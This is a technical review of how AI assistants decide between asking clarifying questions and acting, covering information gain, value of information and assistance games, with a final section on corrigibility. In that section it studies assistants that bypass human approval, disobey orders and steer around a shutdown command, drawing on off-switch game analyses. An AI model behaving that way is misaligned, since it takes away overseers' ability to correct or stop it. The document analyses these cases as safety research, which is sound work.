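The filter made the biggest difference. Without it, the average fell to 27%, slightly below plain prompting, even though the system still calculated information gains. The calculation depends on the list of goals it uses, so a question that neatly divides a list of wrong goals may be of little use.

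Using only the entropy of the answer, without subtracting the noise, lowered performance by 13 points on average. With GPT-4o, performance fell by 5 points on animals, which could be chance, but by 22 on celebrities. A likely reason is that questions about animals tend to have clear answers, while a question such as whether a celebrity is controversial could be answered yes or no even when the questioner knows who the celebrity is. Leaving out the subtraction doesn't save any computation, because both terms use the same answer probabilities.

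The reverse factorisation is the answer-first route from the previous section. Its main problem here is that it requires the entropy of the goal, which is hard to estimate when the goal could be any celebrity. BED-LLM instead uses the entropy of a short answer, which can be calculated from a few token probabilities. The reverse version also took 41 hours to play the 100 animal games with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with about two and a half hours for BED-LLM and 26 minutes for plain prompting.

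BED-LLM uses about 90 seconds of computation per game. That may be acceptable for an assistant planning a holiday, but it is a long time for a quick request on a phone. One alternative is to do the slow calculation during training, as Li and colleagues did when they taught a small Llama model to imitate a Bayesian questioner.

All six models date from 2024: two versions of GPT-4o, two of Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5. None was trained to reason at length before answering, and models that were could give different results, especially for the filter. In Filbry and colleagues' tests, Gemma 4 kept track of the answers well with its reasoning mode on. A filter would help such a model less, so BED-LLM's lead over prompting would probably shrink with current models. The case for subtracting the noise depends less on the model, since asking about holidays is unhelpful however well the assistant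 reasons.

### From animals to film tastes

Choudhury and colleagues also tested BED-LLM on preferences. They took 200 real users' film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and had OpenAI's o3 model summarise each user's tastes in a paragraph. A language model then played the user described in this summary and answered five multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated them from 1 to 5.

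BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, but the improvement was smaller than in Twenty Questions. Choosing questions only by the entropy of their answers did not improve on prompting. Answers to questions about taste can be very noisy. For example, people who share a taste in films may disagree about ice cream, so a question about ice cream has an unpredictable answer but is no use for recommending films.

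The smaller gain is not surprising, because a recommender can do fairly well without identifying the user's exact tastes, since many people like the same popular films. Twenty Questions has one right answer, and each useful question rules out some of the wrong ones. BED-LLM also had far fewer candidates to work with, as it aimed for only five imagined profiles per turn. A real viewer may not closely resemble any of them, yet each question's estimated gain depends only on how those profiles would answer. Preference inference is closer to this test than to guessing animals, so the large improvements in the table above are a poor guide to how much a user would benefit.

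### Who answered the questions

Most of these results come from simulated users. Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025), in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, explain that researchers rely on them because even a platform with millions of users may fail if it launches a dialogue system that hasn't had extensive training for real users.

Their own system is trained on film profiles with facts removed. A large model orders the facts in a profile from general to specific, writes a question for each, and then removes the facts one by one, starting with the most specific. A smaller model, Gemma 7B, learns to ask the question that would restore the next missing fact in the partial profile. In use, it starts with broad questions about genre and moves on to details such as favourite directors.

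Montazeralghaem and colleagues used a second copy of Gemma to simulate the user and found that fine-tuning it significantly improved the results. A questioner's measured quality can therefore depend on how well the simulated user answers, and real users can't be fine-tuned this way.

| System or test | Who answered | What determined the score |
|---|---|---|
| GATE | 388 people | Their own judgments of new cases |
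| OPEN | 255 people | Their own choices between articles |
| Web shopping | GPT-4, told the target product | Match with the target |
| PEBOL | Simulated user | Rank of the right item |
| BED-LLM, Twenty Questions | Language model, told the target | Exact match with the name |
| BED-LLM, films | Language model, given a profile | Ratings by the same model |
| Rebuilding film profiles | Fine-tuned Gemma 7B | Match with the original profile |

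Simulated answers do little harm in Twenty Questions, because whether a zebra has stripes is a matter of fact and a person would give the same answer. With film tastes, the model playing the user has to decide how someone with a certain profile would answer when the profile doesn't cover the question. In BED-LLM's film test, this model also rated the recommendations, so an assumption it made while answering could affect the scores.

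Using the same model to ask and answer questions makes the problem worse. BED-LLM chooses questions by predicting how a user with each goal would answer, and those predictions are unusually accurate when the user is another copy of the questioner. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran tests with different models asking and answering. BED-LLM kept its advantage in Twenty Questions, and on films its benefit was clearest when the two models came from different families, possibly because the prompted questioner had also benefited from being paired with a similar model.

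This is reassuring, but it addresses only some of the differences between simulated and real users. Two language models trained on much of the same text probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. People misread questions, lose patience and change their minds. A simulated user that reads a complete profile before every answer is unlikely to do these things in the same way, and BED-LLM's filter could handle any of them badly.

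Simulated users can also be too cooperative. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) trains a questioner with a reward for exchanges that increase the probability of the true goal. If the simulated user gives away the goal in response to a generic question such as "Can you tell me more?", the questioner can earn the reward without learning to ask good questions. The training has to give high rewards only to questions that really seek clarification.

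OPEN provides the direct evidence from human participants that calculating which question to ask works better than prompting a language model for one. In that study, 44 people answered OPEN's questions and 48 answered GPT-4's. It covered one task and used two-option questions and a language model from 2023.

### When there is no list of goals

Calculating expected information gain requires knowing what the information is about. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, point out that this isn't always clear in interviews, journalism or oral history. A recruiter could ask whether a candidate is willing to relocate or whether the candidate prefers coffee to tea. Each answer could provide one bit, but the recruiter cares only about the first. An interviewer may also discover something that wasn't on any list of goals, such as that the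 candidate once worked at NASA.

The coffee example is a weaker objection when the assistant is trying to learn a particular goal. If the recruiter wants to know whether the candidate suits the job, the coffee question has a gain of zero, just like the question about holiday photos. Two questions with equal gains about the goal can still differ in practical importance. *Value of information*, covered in the next section, measures this importance in units of reward. The NASA example is harder to answer, because a gain calculated over listed goals doesn't count the discovery of an unlisted one.

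One response is to let a language model judge what is worth asking. De Lima and Yang tested whether different models agree on this. They asked 11 open-weight models whether each of 142 short arguments on controversial topics was worth pursuing for each of 71 objectives. The score was the probability the model assigned to "yes". Scores from most pairs of models had a correlation between 0.20 and 0.60. In one case, the largest Llama gave an argument about multi-party systems a score of 1.00 for an interview on whether "we should oppose collectivism", while all three Qwen models gave it 0.00.

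These differences added up over a long interview. In a 100-step simulation, each model repeatedly chose which of seven possible views to ask a respondent about. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average and Qwen2.5 14B covered 45, although the rest of the system was the same. A designer who switches language models may therefore unintentionally change which subjects an assistant asks about.

The models also didn't reliably avoid repetition. With an instruction that repeated information was less valuable, Qwen2.5 14B's average score for views very similar to ones the respondent had already confirmed fell from 0.82 without the respondent's history to 0.26 with it. The 7B version's score didn't fall this way. Without the instruction, adding the history hardly changed the 14B model's score either, from 0.90 to 0.89. An explicit belief could reduce repetition, since a question has little expected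 gain once its answer is nearly certain.

To isolate the models' judgments, De Lima and Yang's simulation omits written questions and uses a virtual coin flip to determine whether the respondent confirms each view. It shows that language models differ in what they judge worth asking, but it doesn't show which of them would interview a person best.

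## Choosing between acting and asking

Even a well-chosen question may not be worth the user's time. To find out, an assistant has to compare how well it expects to do by acting now with how well it expects to do after getting an answer. Both estimates need a rule for choosing an action based on the assistant's beliefs.

### From a belief to an action

The simplest rule is to act on the most probable goal, but this ignores the payoffs. In the photo example, the assistant would archive, because A (archive) has a probability of 0.5. If the belief were instead 0.3 on A, 0.2 on B (remove duplicates) and 0.5 on C (delete all), the assistant would delete everything, with a 0.5 probability of losing 40 or 100.

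A better rule is to maximise expected reward. Writing $U(a,g)$ for the payoff of action $a$ when the goal is $g$, the assistant chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\,U(a,g).$$

With the original belief of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, archiving is worth $5 - 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.9$, removing duplicates is worth 1.1 and deleting everything is worth −60. With the altered belief, archiving is worth 3 and deleting is worth −33, so the assistant archives even though the user more likely wants deletion. If the probabilities of A and B stay in a ratio of five to three, deletion becomes the best immediate action only when the probability of C exceeds about 92%.

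The payoffs determine this threshold, so nobody has to choose it. GOOD instead requires a fixed win rate of 0.85 to treat a goal as certain, whether the user would lose a few minutes or all their photos from a mistake.

### The Q_MDP rule

Many tasks take several actions. The Q_MDP rule handles these by solving an easier problem for each goal. A planner computes $Q_g(s,a)$, the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible with $g$ known. The assistant averages these values over its belief and picks the action with the highest average:

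$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(s,a).$$

CLIPS uses this rule with costs in place of rewards. It can work well under uncertainty. In one of CLIPS's puzzles, the human asks the robot to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so the robot unlocks that one.

The flaw is that $Q_g$ treats the goal as known from the next step onwards, whatever the assistant does now. Suppose the photo assistant can also wait for a moment without lowering the payoff. Q_MDP gives waiting a value of 10 under every goal, because the assistant would supposedly know the goal by then and earn the full payoff. Asking lowers the payoff by 1, so its value is only 9. The assistant therefore waits, learns nothing and faces the same choice again. Without the option to wait, it would ask, but a question about the weather would score just as high because Q_MDP gives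 no value to information itself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say CLIPS is limited because it can't act to gather information, and they suggest planning over beliefs instead. Their experiments don't show how much this limit hurts performance. CLIPS fixed its belief after the human's actions and instructions and then planned its help, so it had no opportunity to ask.

### Planning over beliefs

Belief-space planning counts the change in belief as one of an action's effects. Write $b^{a,o}$ for the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$, such as an answer. Leaving out the physical state, the value of a belief is

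$$V(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_g b(g)\,r(a,g) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

If the photo user reliably answers "Which of these three did you mean?", any answer identifies the goal and makes a payoff of 10 available. Ignoring the discount factor, asking is worth $10 - 1 = 9$, compared with 3.9 for archiving immediately. A question about the weather leaves the belief unchanged, so asking it and then archiving is worth only 2.9.

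The full calculation grows quickly. With five possible questions and two answers to each, looking three questions ahead means 1,000 possible conversations. Most systems therefore look one question ahead and assume that the assistant will act once it has the answer.

### Value of information

Looking one question ahead gives the *value of information*, the expected improvement in the decision:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_a \sum_g b(g \mid y,q)\,U(a,g) \;-\; \max_a \sum_g b(g)\,U(a,g).$$

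The assistant asks the best question if its value exceeds its cost, and otherwise acts. The table applies this rule to the reliable question and three questions from the previous section, using the same invented answer probabilities.

| Question | Information gain, bits | Value of information | Value minus cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these three did you mean? | 1.49 | 6.10 | 5.10 |
| Should anything be permanently deleted? | 0.66 | 3.87 | 2.87 |
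| Will you want to look at these photos again? | 0.44 | 0.03 | −0.97 |
| Did you take most of them on holiday? | 0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The question about looking at the photos again provides two-thirds as much information as the one about deletion, but less than a hundredth of the value. If the user answers "yes", archiving remains the best action. A "no" raises the probability of C to 82%, but the chance of A still makes deletion too risky. The assistant would then switch to removing duplicates, which is worth only 0.14 more than archiving (2.57 versus 2.43).

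The value of a question can also depend on earlier answers. After a "yes" to the deletion question, the value of asking about revisiting the photos rises from 0.03 to 0.83, because the two answers together can make deletion safe enough. A one-step calculation that values the second question on its own leaves out this increase. The 0.83 is still less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant would stop after one question and remove the duplicates.

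An answer can also give permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) keeps a record of what the user has authorised alongside the belief, and an answer can be valuable because it changes either one. An assistant that is already 99% sure the user wants the photos deleted may still need a "yes" before it deletes them.

### Estimating the value with a language model

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to supply most of the terms in this formula. The model proposes questions, predicts the answer to each under each candidate goal, and outputs a new belief for each possible answer. Code then computes the values and subtracts a penalty for asking. With five yes-or-no questions and three goals, one turn requires ten new beliefs and 15 sets of predicted answers.

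The researchers tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping. It matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the baselines' settings for each condition. One baseline asked questions until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as much as correctly naming an animal, so a single threshold cannot suit both tasks.

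The new beliefs come from in-context updating, which can make a useless question appear valuable. With coherent beliefs, a question has no value if the same action is best after every answer. In the answer-first example from the section on updating beliefs, the beliefs are incoherent and a "yes" has a probability of 0.7. Archiving is best after either answer, so asking can't change the decision. But archiving is worth 5.85 after a "yes" and 4.55 after a "no", an average of 5.46. The formula therefore gives the question a value of 1.56, which exceeds the penalty of 1 for asking, so the assistant asks. Computing the new beliefs by Bayes' rule would prevent this.

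*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) also considers what an assistant can learn by acting first and letting the user correct it. Suppose the photo assistant archives at once and is wrong half the time. The user can fully reverse a wrong choice and explain the right one, but doing both lowers the value of the outcome by 2. Acting first is then worth $10 - 0.5 \times 2 = 9$, the same as asking. If a correction lowers the value by less than 2, the assistant should act first, but this doesn't apply to permanent deletion, which the user can't reverse.

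Their system, REVOIR, did best when it could use such corrections. On ambiguous factual questions, it was the only method tested that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once users could correct its answers. The researchers also built a version that chose questions by information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini as the backbone and final answers, this version was about as accurate as REVOIR but asked more questions. When simply prompted to reason and decide for itself, the same model asked very few questions, especially at higher reasoning effort.

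The second test involved cooking for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Without those examples, REVOIR satisfied 49.5%, so part of its lead came from better beliefs about users rather than a better rule for asking.

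Language models played the users in both tests. On the factual questions, human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was acceptable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that sampling many reasoned responses and choosing among them could beat REVOIR at its medium and high settings, but only by using up to two to four times as many tokens.

### GUIDE: inferring a utility function first

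GUIDE, the investment adviser by Tiwari and colleagues, separates learning preferences from making the decision. It represents a user by 200 weighted samples, each assigning importance to qualities such as low risk or income. After removing portfolios that break a firm rule the user has stated, GUIDE recommends the one with the highest average score across the samples. No language model chooses the recommendation, so a designer can trace it to particular weights and rules.

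GUIDE's rule for choosing questions falls between information gain and value of information. It favors questions that reduce uncertainty about how the user would rank the portfolios, so it ignores uncertainty about the weights that doesn't affect the ranking. However, it still rewards learning which of the two worst portfolios is worse, which doesn't affect the recommendation.

Tiwari and colleagues tested GUIDE with five simulated investors, 50 runs for each, and 75 portfolios. They measured *regret*, the difference in the investor's true utility between the best portfolio and the recommended one. After one turn, the average regret was 0.278 for GUIDE, 0.678 for OPEN and 0.651 for PEBOL. By the fifth turn, GUIDE's had fallen to 0.038, over 90% below the other two. Part of this lead may come from the language models, because GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7 while the researchers' versions of OPEN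 and PEBOL used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A version of GUIDE limited to pairwise comparisons started with almost the same regret (0.279), so its varied questions didn't cause the early advantage. Versions without the survey-based prior or the search for relevant preferences started above 0.44.

GUIDE also limits its calls to the language model. Code scores all the candidate questions as templates, and the model phrases only the selected one. Scoring a free-text answer takes one more call.

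### AssistanceZero: planning with a learned goal predictor

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied a much larger planning problem. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, a block-building game, while an assistant tries to help without seeing the plan. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas most earlier assistance games had around ten or fewer. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

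The assistant uses a neural network to predict, from the history of the game, which of ten block types belongs at each of 1,100 positions. It doesn't list the goals. The network also predicts the human's next action, proposes actions for the assistant and estimates future reward. During training, a tree search uses these predictions to simulate sequences of actions, and the network learns to imitate the actions the search favours. The prior comes from a dataset of houses, and no language model is involved.

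Predicting each position separately makes the problem manageable, but it loses information about which blocks belong together. If a flat roof and a pitched roof are equally likely, for example, the separate predictions also give some probability to mixtures of the two that nobody would build. Later observations can correct this, since the network makes new predictions as the person builds.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that has to learn good actions directly from the reward. The table shows results with a simulated human on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training.

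| Assistant | House completed | Human's block actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, most helpful version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search during play | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

Removing the tree search after training did not change performance, so the computationally heavy planning was needed only during training. An assistant built this way could respond quickly, and it makes no language-model calls.

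In one study, 16 people each built the same house several times under different conditions. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for a model trained to imitate a human assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. Participants were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would remove others like them.

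This is good evidence that assistance games aren't limited to small problems. But the assistant couldn't ask questions, and the reward came directly from comparing blocks with a plan. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to extend the method to conversation, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete, but they didn't test this extension.

### Do models know when they know enough?

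Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models can recognise when missing information doesn't matter. Suppose a group choosing a flat hasn't said whether it cares more about light or quiet. If the same flat is best either way, the assistant should choose it without asking. Writing $\Gamma(p)$ for the acceptable actions under preferences $p$, the assistant should act whenever

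$$\bigcap_{p} \Gamma(p) \neq \varnothing,$$

that is, when at least one action is acceptable under every set of preferences that fits what is known. If there is no such action, but each set of preferences has an acceptable action of its own, the assistant should ask. And if no flat meets the budget at all, knowing more about tastes won't help. The assistant should instead propose relaxing a constraint.

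The shared-action rule needs no probabilities, so it can be more cautious than value of information. With 98% on A and 1% each on B and C, archiving the photos has an expected value of 9.77 and asking has 9, so value of information favours archiving. The shared-action rule still requires a question because archiving isn't best under B or C.

The benchmark has 4,320 tasks on allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching people. Exact solvers supply the correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right type of decision on 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on tasks where it should have acted. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors on such tasks (468 of 551).

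This seems to conflict with REVOIR's results, where prompted models asked too little. One possible explanation is that *Ask, Relax, or Act?* tells models in the prompt that a preference is missing, which may lead them to ask, while a user's ambiguous request gives no such signal. The two studies also used different models, so a designer can't assume that a model will err in the same direction on every task.

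Accuracy also depended on how the prompt specified the response. On 2,160 of the tasks, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out the required fields, and to 97.6% when it also requested supporting evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Claude's accuracy rose from 85.7% to 94.2% with the same two changes. Requesting evidence makes the model write out part of what an explicit layer would compute.

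### When a language model picks the action

In GOOD, Ma and colleagues also have the language model choose the action, given the conversation and the ranked goals. This requires no table of payoffs and allows any action the model can describe.

The disadvantage is that the action may not follow from the probabilities. The model could delete the photos when C has a probability of only 60%, because no part of the system multiplies the remaining 40% by the damage a wrong deletion would do. The model also reads the whole conversation, so it could base its action on that instead of the listed probabilities. The probabilities would then appear to explain the action without having influenced it.

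To show that the belief influences the action, an experiment would have to change the stored probabilities while keeping the conversation fixed. For example, a researcher could swap the probabilities of A and C and check whether the assistant's choice changes. A finer test would raise the probability of C in small steps. With the photo payoffs in the prompt and no option to ask, the assistant should switch to deletion at about 92%. If the researcher then made deletion reversible, the switch should happen at a lower probability. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) points out that different combinations of beliefs and losses can explain the same choice, so it is important to vary the probabilities and the payoffs separately. A control condition would reword the conversation but keep the stored probabilities fixed, which should leave the assistant's choice unchanged.

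No published study appears to have run this experiment on an assistant's stored goals, but several have examined how models' beliefs relate to their actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) told models how probable an event had to be before they acted, then estimated the thresholds they actually used. The models' actions varied systematically with something like a degree of belief, but didn't always fit both the probabilities they stated and the thresholds they were given. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that models in strategic games often failed to turn their beliefs into the best choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a test that allows an agent some poor choices as long as its actions relate coherently to its beliefs.

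The closest measurement of the loss comes from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They had the open model gpt-oss-20b find its way through a grid with a key and a locked door, and estimated its beliefs about its situation from its internal activity. They defined the belief–action gap as the expected value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best one under that belief:

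$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[v(s,a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[v(s,a)\big],$$

where $v(s,a)$ is the value the model appears to place on the result of action $a$ in state $s$. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three failures that the researchers picked out as illustrations, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. These averages are only rough, because the researchers had to infer $v$ from the model's choices. The fitted values predicted only 45.2% of new actions after reasoning, in a task with four possible actions.

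Okcu and colleagues also replaced the model's reasoning with text from another decision, and the model's choice usually followed the new text. Editing the model's internal activity had much less effect. This suggests that a belief written into the prompt as a list of probabilities could influence an action, but much less than a page of reasoning that leads towards one move.

A designer can avoid relying on that influence by having the language model propose actions and code choose among them. REVOIR does this by prompting a model to score a proposed action under each candidate goal, then averaging the scores, weighted by the belief. The action then follows from the belief by construction, but it can still be wrong if the model underestimates how much the user would mind losing the photos.

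## Whether the assistant still defers when its prior is a learned model

An assistant that acts on its own estimate will sometimes be wrong, so the user needs a way to stop it. Soares and colleagues (2015) call a system *corrigible* if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", a definition quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). Assistance games were expected to produce corrigibility without a special rule, because an assistant that is unsure of the reward has a reason to let the human decide. The strength of that reason depends on the assistant's probabilities, and many of these now come from a language model.

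### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to one decision. A robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human, and only the human knows $U$. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth zero), or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

A rational human blocks the action exactly when $U$ is negative. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ on average, and acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$. The difference is

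$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \mathbb{E}[U] = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)],$$

because $\max(U,0)-U$ is zero for a good action and $-U$ for a bad one. The right-hand side is the expected size of the harm that the human would prevent. It can't be negative, so waiting is never worse than acting. Waiting is never worse than switching off either, and it is strictly better than both if the robot gives some probability to a good outcome and some to a bad one.

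This proof assumes that waiting doesn't reduce the payoff. If waiting reduces it by $c$, the robot does better to act once the expected harm falls below $c$. The table shows this calculation for deleting all the photos, with the payoffs given earlier (−100 under A, −40 under B, 10 under C) and a penalty of 1 for interrupting the user.

| Belief in A, B and C | Harm avoided by waiting | Delete at once | Propose deletion and wait |
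|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 62 | −60 | 1 |
| 0.004, 0.003, 0.993 | 0.52 | 9.41 | 8.93 |
| Only C on the list | 0 | 10 | 9 |

The 62 in the first row matters less than its size suggests, because an assistant with that belief wouldn't delete anything anyway. Archiving the photos or asking which goal is right is worth more. The second row matters more, because there the assistant does delete the photos. It still gives A and B a little probability, but too little to justify interrupting anyone. If the original prior describes users correctly, deleting loses 60 on average, whereas waiting would have gained 1. In the third row, the language model never proposed A or B, so the assistant has no incentive to wait.

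If A and B stay in a ratio of five to three, the assistant stops checking once C passes 98.7%. This threshold is higher than the 92% at which deletion became the best action when the assistant couldn't ask, but a model that outputs confident percentages can still cross it.

The human also has to decide well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose belief about $U$ is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they derive the incentive to wait, measured against the better of acting and switching off:

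$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{override}).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, $\pi'$ is its slope, and an override is any decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if overrides came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

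An overconfident assistant has a small $\sigma^2$, so even a little human error can make it act instead of deferring. Suppose the photo user misreads the confirmation message one time in twenty, in either direction. Under the original prior, waiting still beats deleting at once by 58.8, before subtracting any penalty for asking. Under the overconfident belief, that advantage disappears even with no penalty.

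### Wrong rewards and missing features

The proof assumes that the assistant's belief about $U$ is correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examined a case where it isn't. In his game, a risky path is worth $2-52\theta$ and a safe one is worth 1, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One time in ten, a programming error flips a sign, and the assistant evaluates the risky path as $2+52\theta$. It then takes that path whatever the human orders, because both possible values, 2 and 54, exceed 1. In 5% of games the assistant is faulty and $\theta=1$, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5. All other cases can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever strategy they use.

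Adding a shutdown command partway along the risky path doesn't help. The command is evidence about $\theta$, but in the faulty assistant's model, stopping isn't better under any value of $\theta$. The same is true of the photo assistant with only C on its list. Carey demonstrates the failure with a wrong reward function and writes that a trivial modification would produce it with a wrong prior.

Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the assistant to obey the shutdown command, the human can order the safe path and shut down any assistant that takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the assistant can avoid the place where the command works, the faulty version does so. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working assistant shut itself down. Giving the assistant exactly the reward it would lose by stopping works if avoiding the command slightly lowers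 its reward, but fails if avoiding the command slightly raises it. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have a slight incentive to keep that module. He considers this feasible but doesn't supply a design.

A sign error is an extreme case. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies milder errors in a repeated game where the human gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. The paper first proves that if the human sometimes gives poor orders, a robot that has the right model and infers what she wants does better than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it follows fewer orders, until it follows only the good ones.

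In simulations with ten relevant features, a robot whose model left some of them out disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than if it had obeyed blindly. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still eventually gained as much as possible from its independence. For a designer using a language model, this favours a long and varied candidate set over a short one. Variety matters because an extra feature lets the robot make sense of an order it would otherwise dismiss, which twenty rewordings of "archive the photos" would not do.

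They also show that a robot will follow the human's first order if it ignores any prior and picks the weights that make her orders most probable. This holds whenever some weights within a generous limit would make that order the best action. A robot that uses a prior may not follow the order, because a bad enough prior can outweigh it. Ignoring the prior also protects the robot against misjudging how consistent the human is, which can change what a Bayesian robot does. But a language model's prior is meant to help a user who has said very little, and ignoring it gives up that help.

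Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks how often its model, fitted to a single order, would have chosen the same action. If the agreement is poor, it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no lasting damage when none were. Carey points out that the test can fail because a robot that can't tell two actions apart may predict the human perfectly and still always carry out the wrong one. A language model that treats "remove the photos from this phone" and "delete the photos" as the same request would pass the test in this way.

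### When each side knows something different

Even with correct models, deference can be the wrong choice. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the assistant knows. In the paper's main example, a person wants help deleting files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

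| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can't tell which code it has. Her best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and waits only with newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

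Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, it is hard to predict how changes in information or communication affect deference. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always waited for the human when she could see only the first digit of her version number, but acted alone on some code when she could see the full number. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues constructed these examples and leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

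They also show that an assistant can always defer with no loss of payoff if it can tell the human everything it has observed and asking is free. This is encouraging for language models, which can write, "40 of these photos aren't backed up anywhere. Delete them?" But users have limited attention and are unlikely to read a message that describes 3,000 files.

A harder problem is that when an assistant skips approval, the user may not be able to tell whether it had good reason to, because it knows something she doesn't, or its prior is just too confident. Garber and colleagues also warn that the payoff in a model may omit part of what people care about, so a policy that maximises that payoff by avoiding shutdown can still be undesirable.

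### A ceiling on what the human can convey

So far the human's decision has been final whenever the assistant waits. In the block-building game by Lazarski and Fisac, the robot only watches the human's moves and then makes its own. A *literal* robot assumes that she ignores it and picks at random among her best moves. If the true goal has prior $b$ and $k$ best moves, the other goal has $m$ best moves, and the observed move is best under both, then even a perfectly rational human can raise the robot's belief in the true goal only to

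$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b + k\,(1-b)}.$$

In the blocks example, $k$ is 1 and $m$ is 2. This gives the ceiling of $2b/(1+b)$ from the first section, so no move of hers can help when the prior is below one third. Her alternative, placing a block on top, fits only the wrong shape.

Their solution adds two steps of reasoning. First, the human considers how a literal robot that occasionally makes mistakes would respond to each of her moves. If she wants the second shape, she has a slight reason to place her block on top, because that move leaves the robot less uncertain and less likely to make a mistake. If she wants the first shape, she still has to place it at the side. Second, a *pragmatic* robot expects her to reason this way, so it interprets a block at the side as meaning the first shape and a block on top as meaning the second. As she becomes perfectly consistent, the probability it assigns to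 her true goal approaches 1, as long as its prior for that goal was above zero.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that this gives an optimal pair of policies if every goal has its own signalling move and signalling leaves the human no worse off. The time needed to check these conditions grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has. Lazarski and Fisac do not cover games in which one move signals several goals, which they leave to future work.

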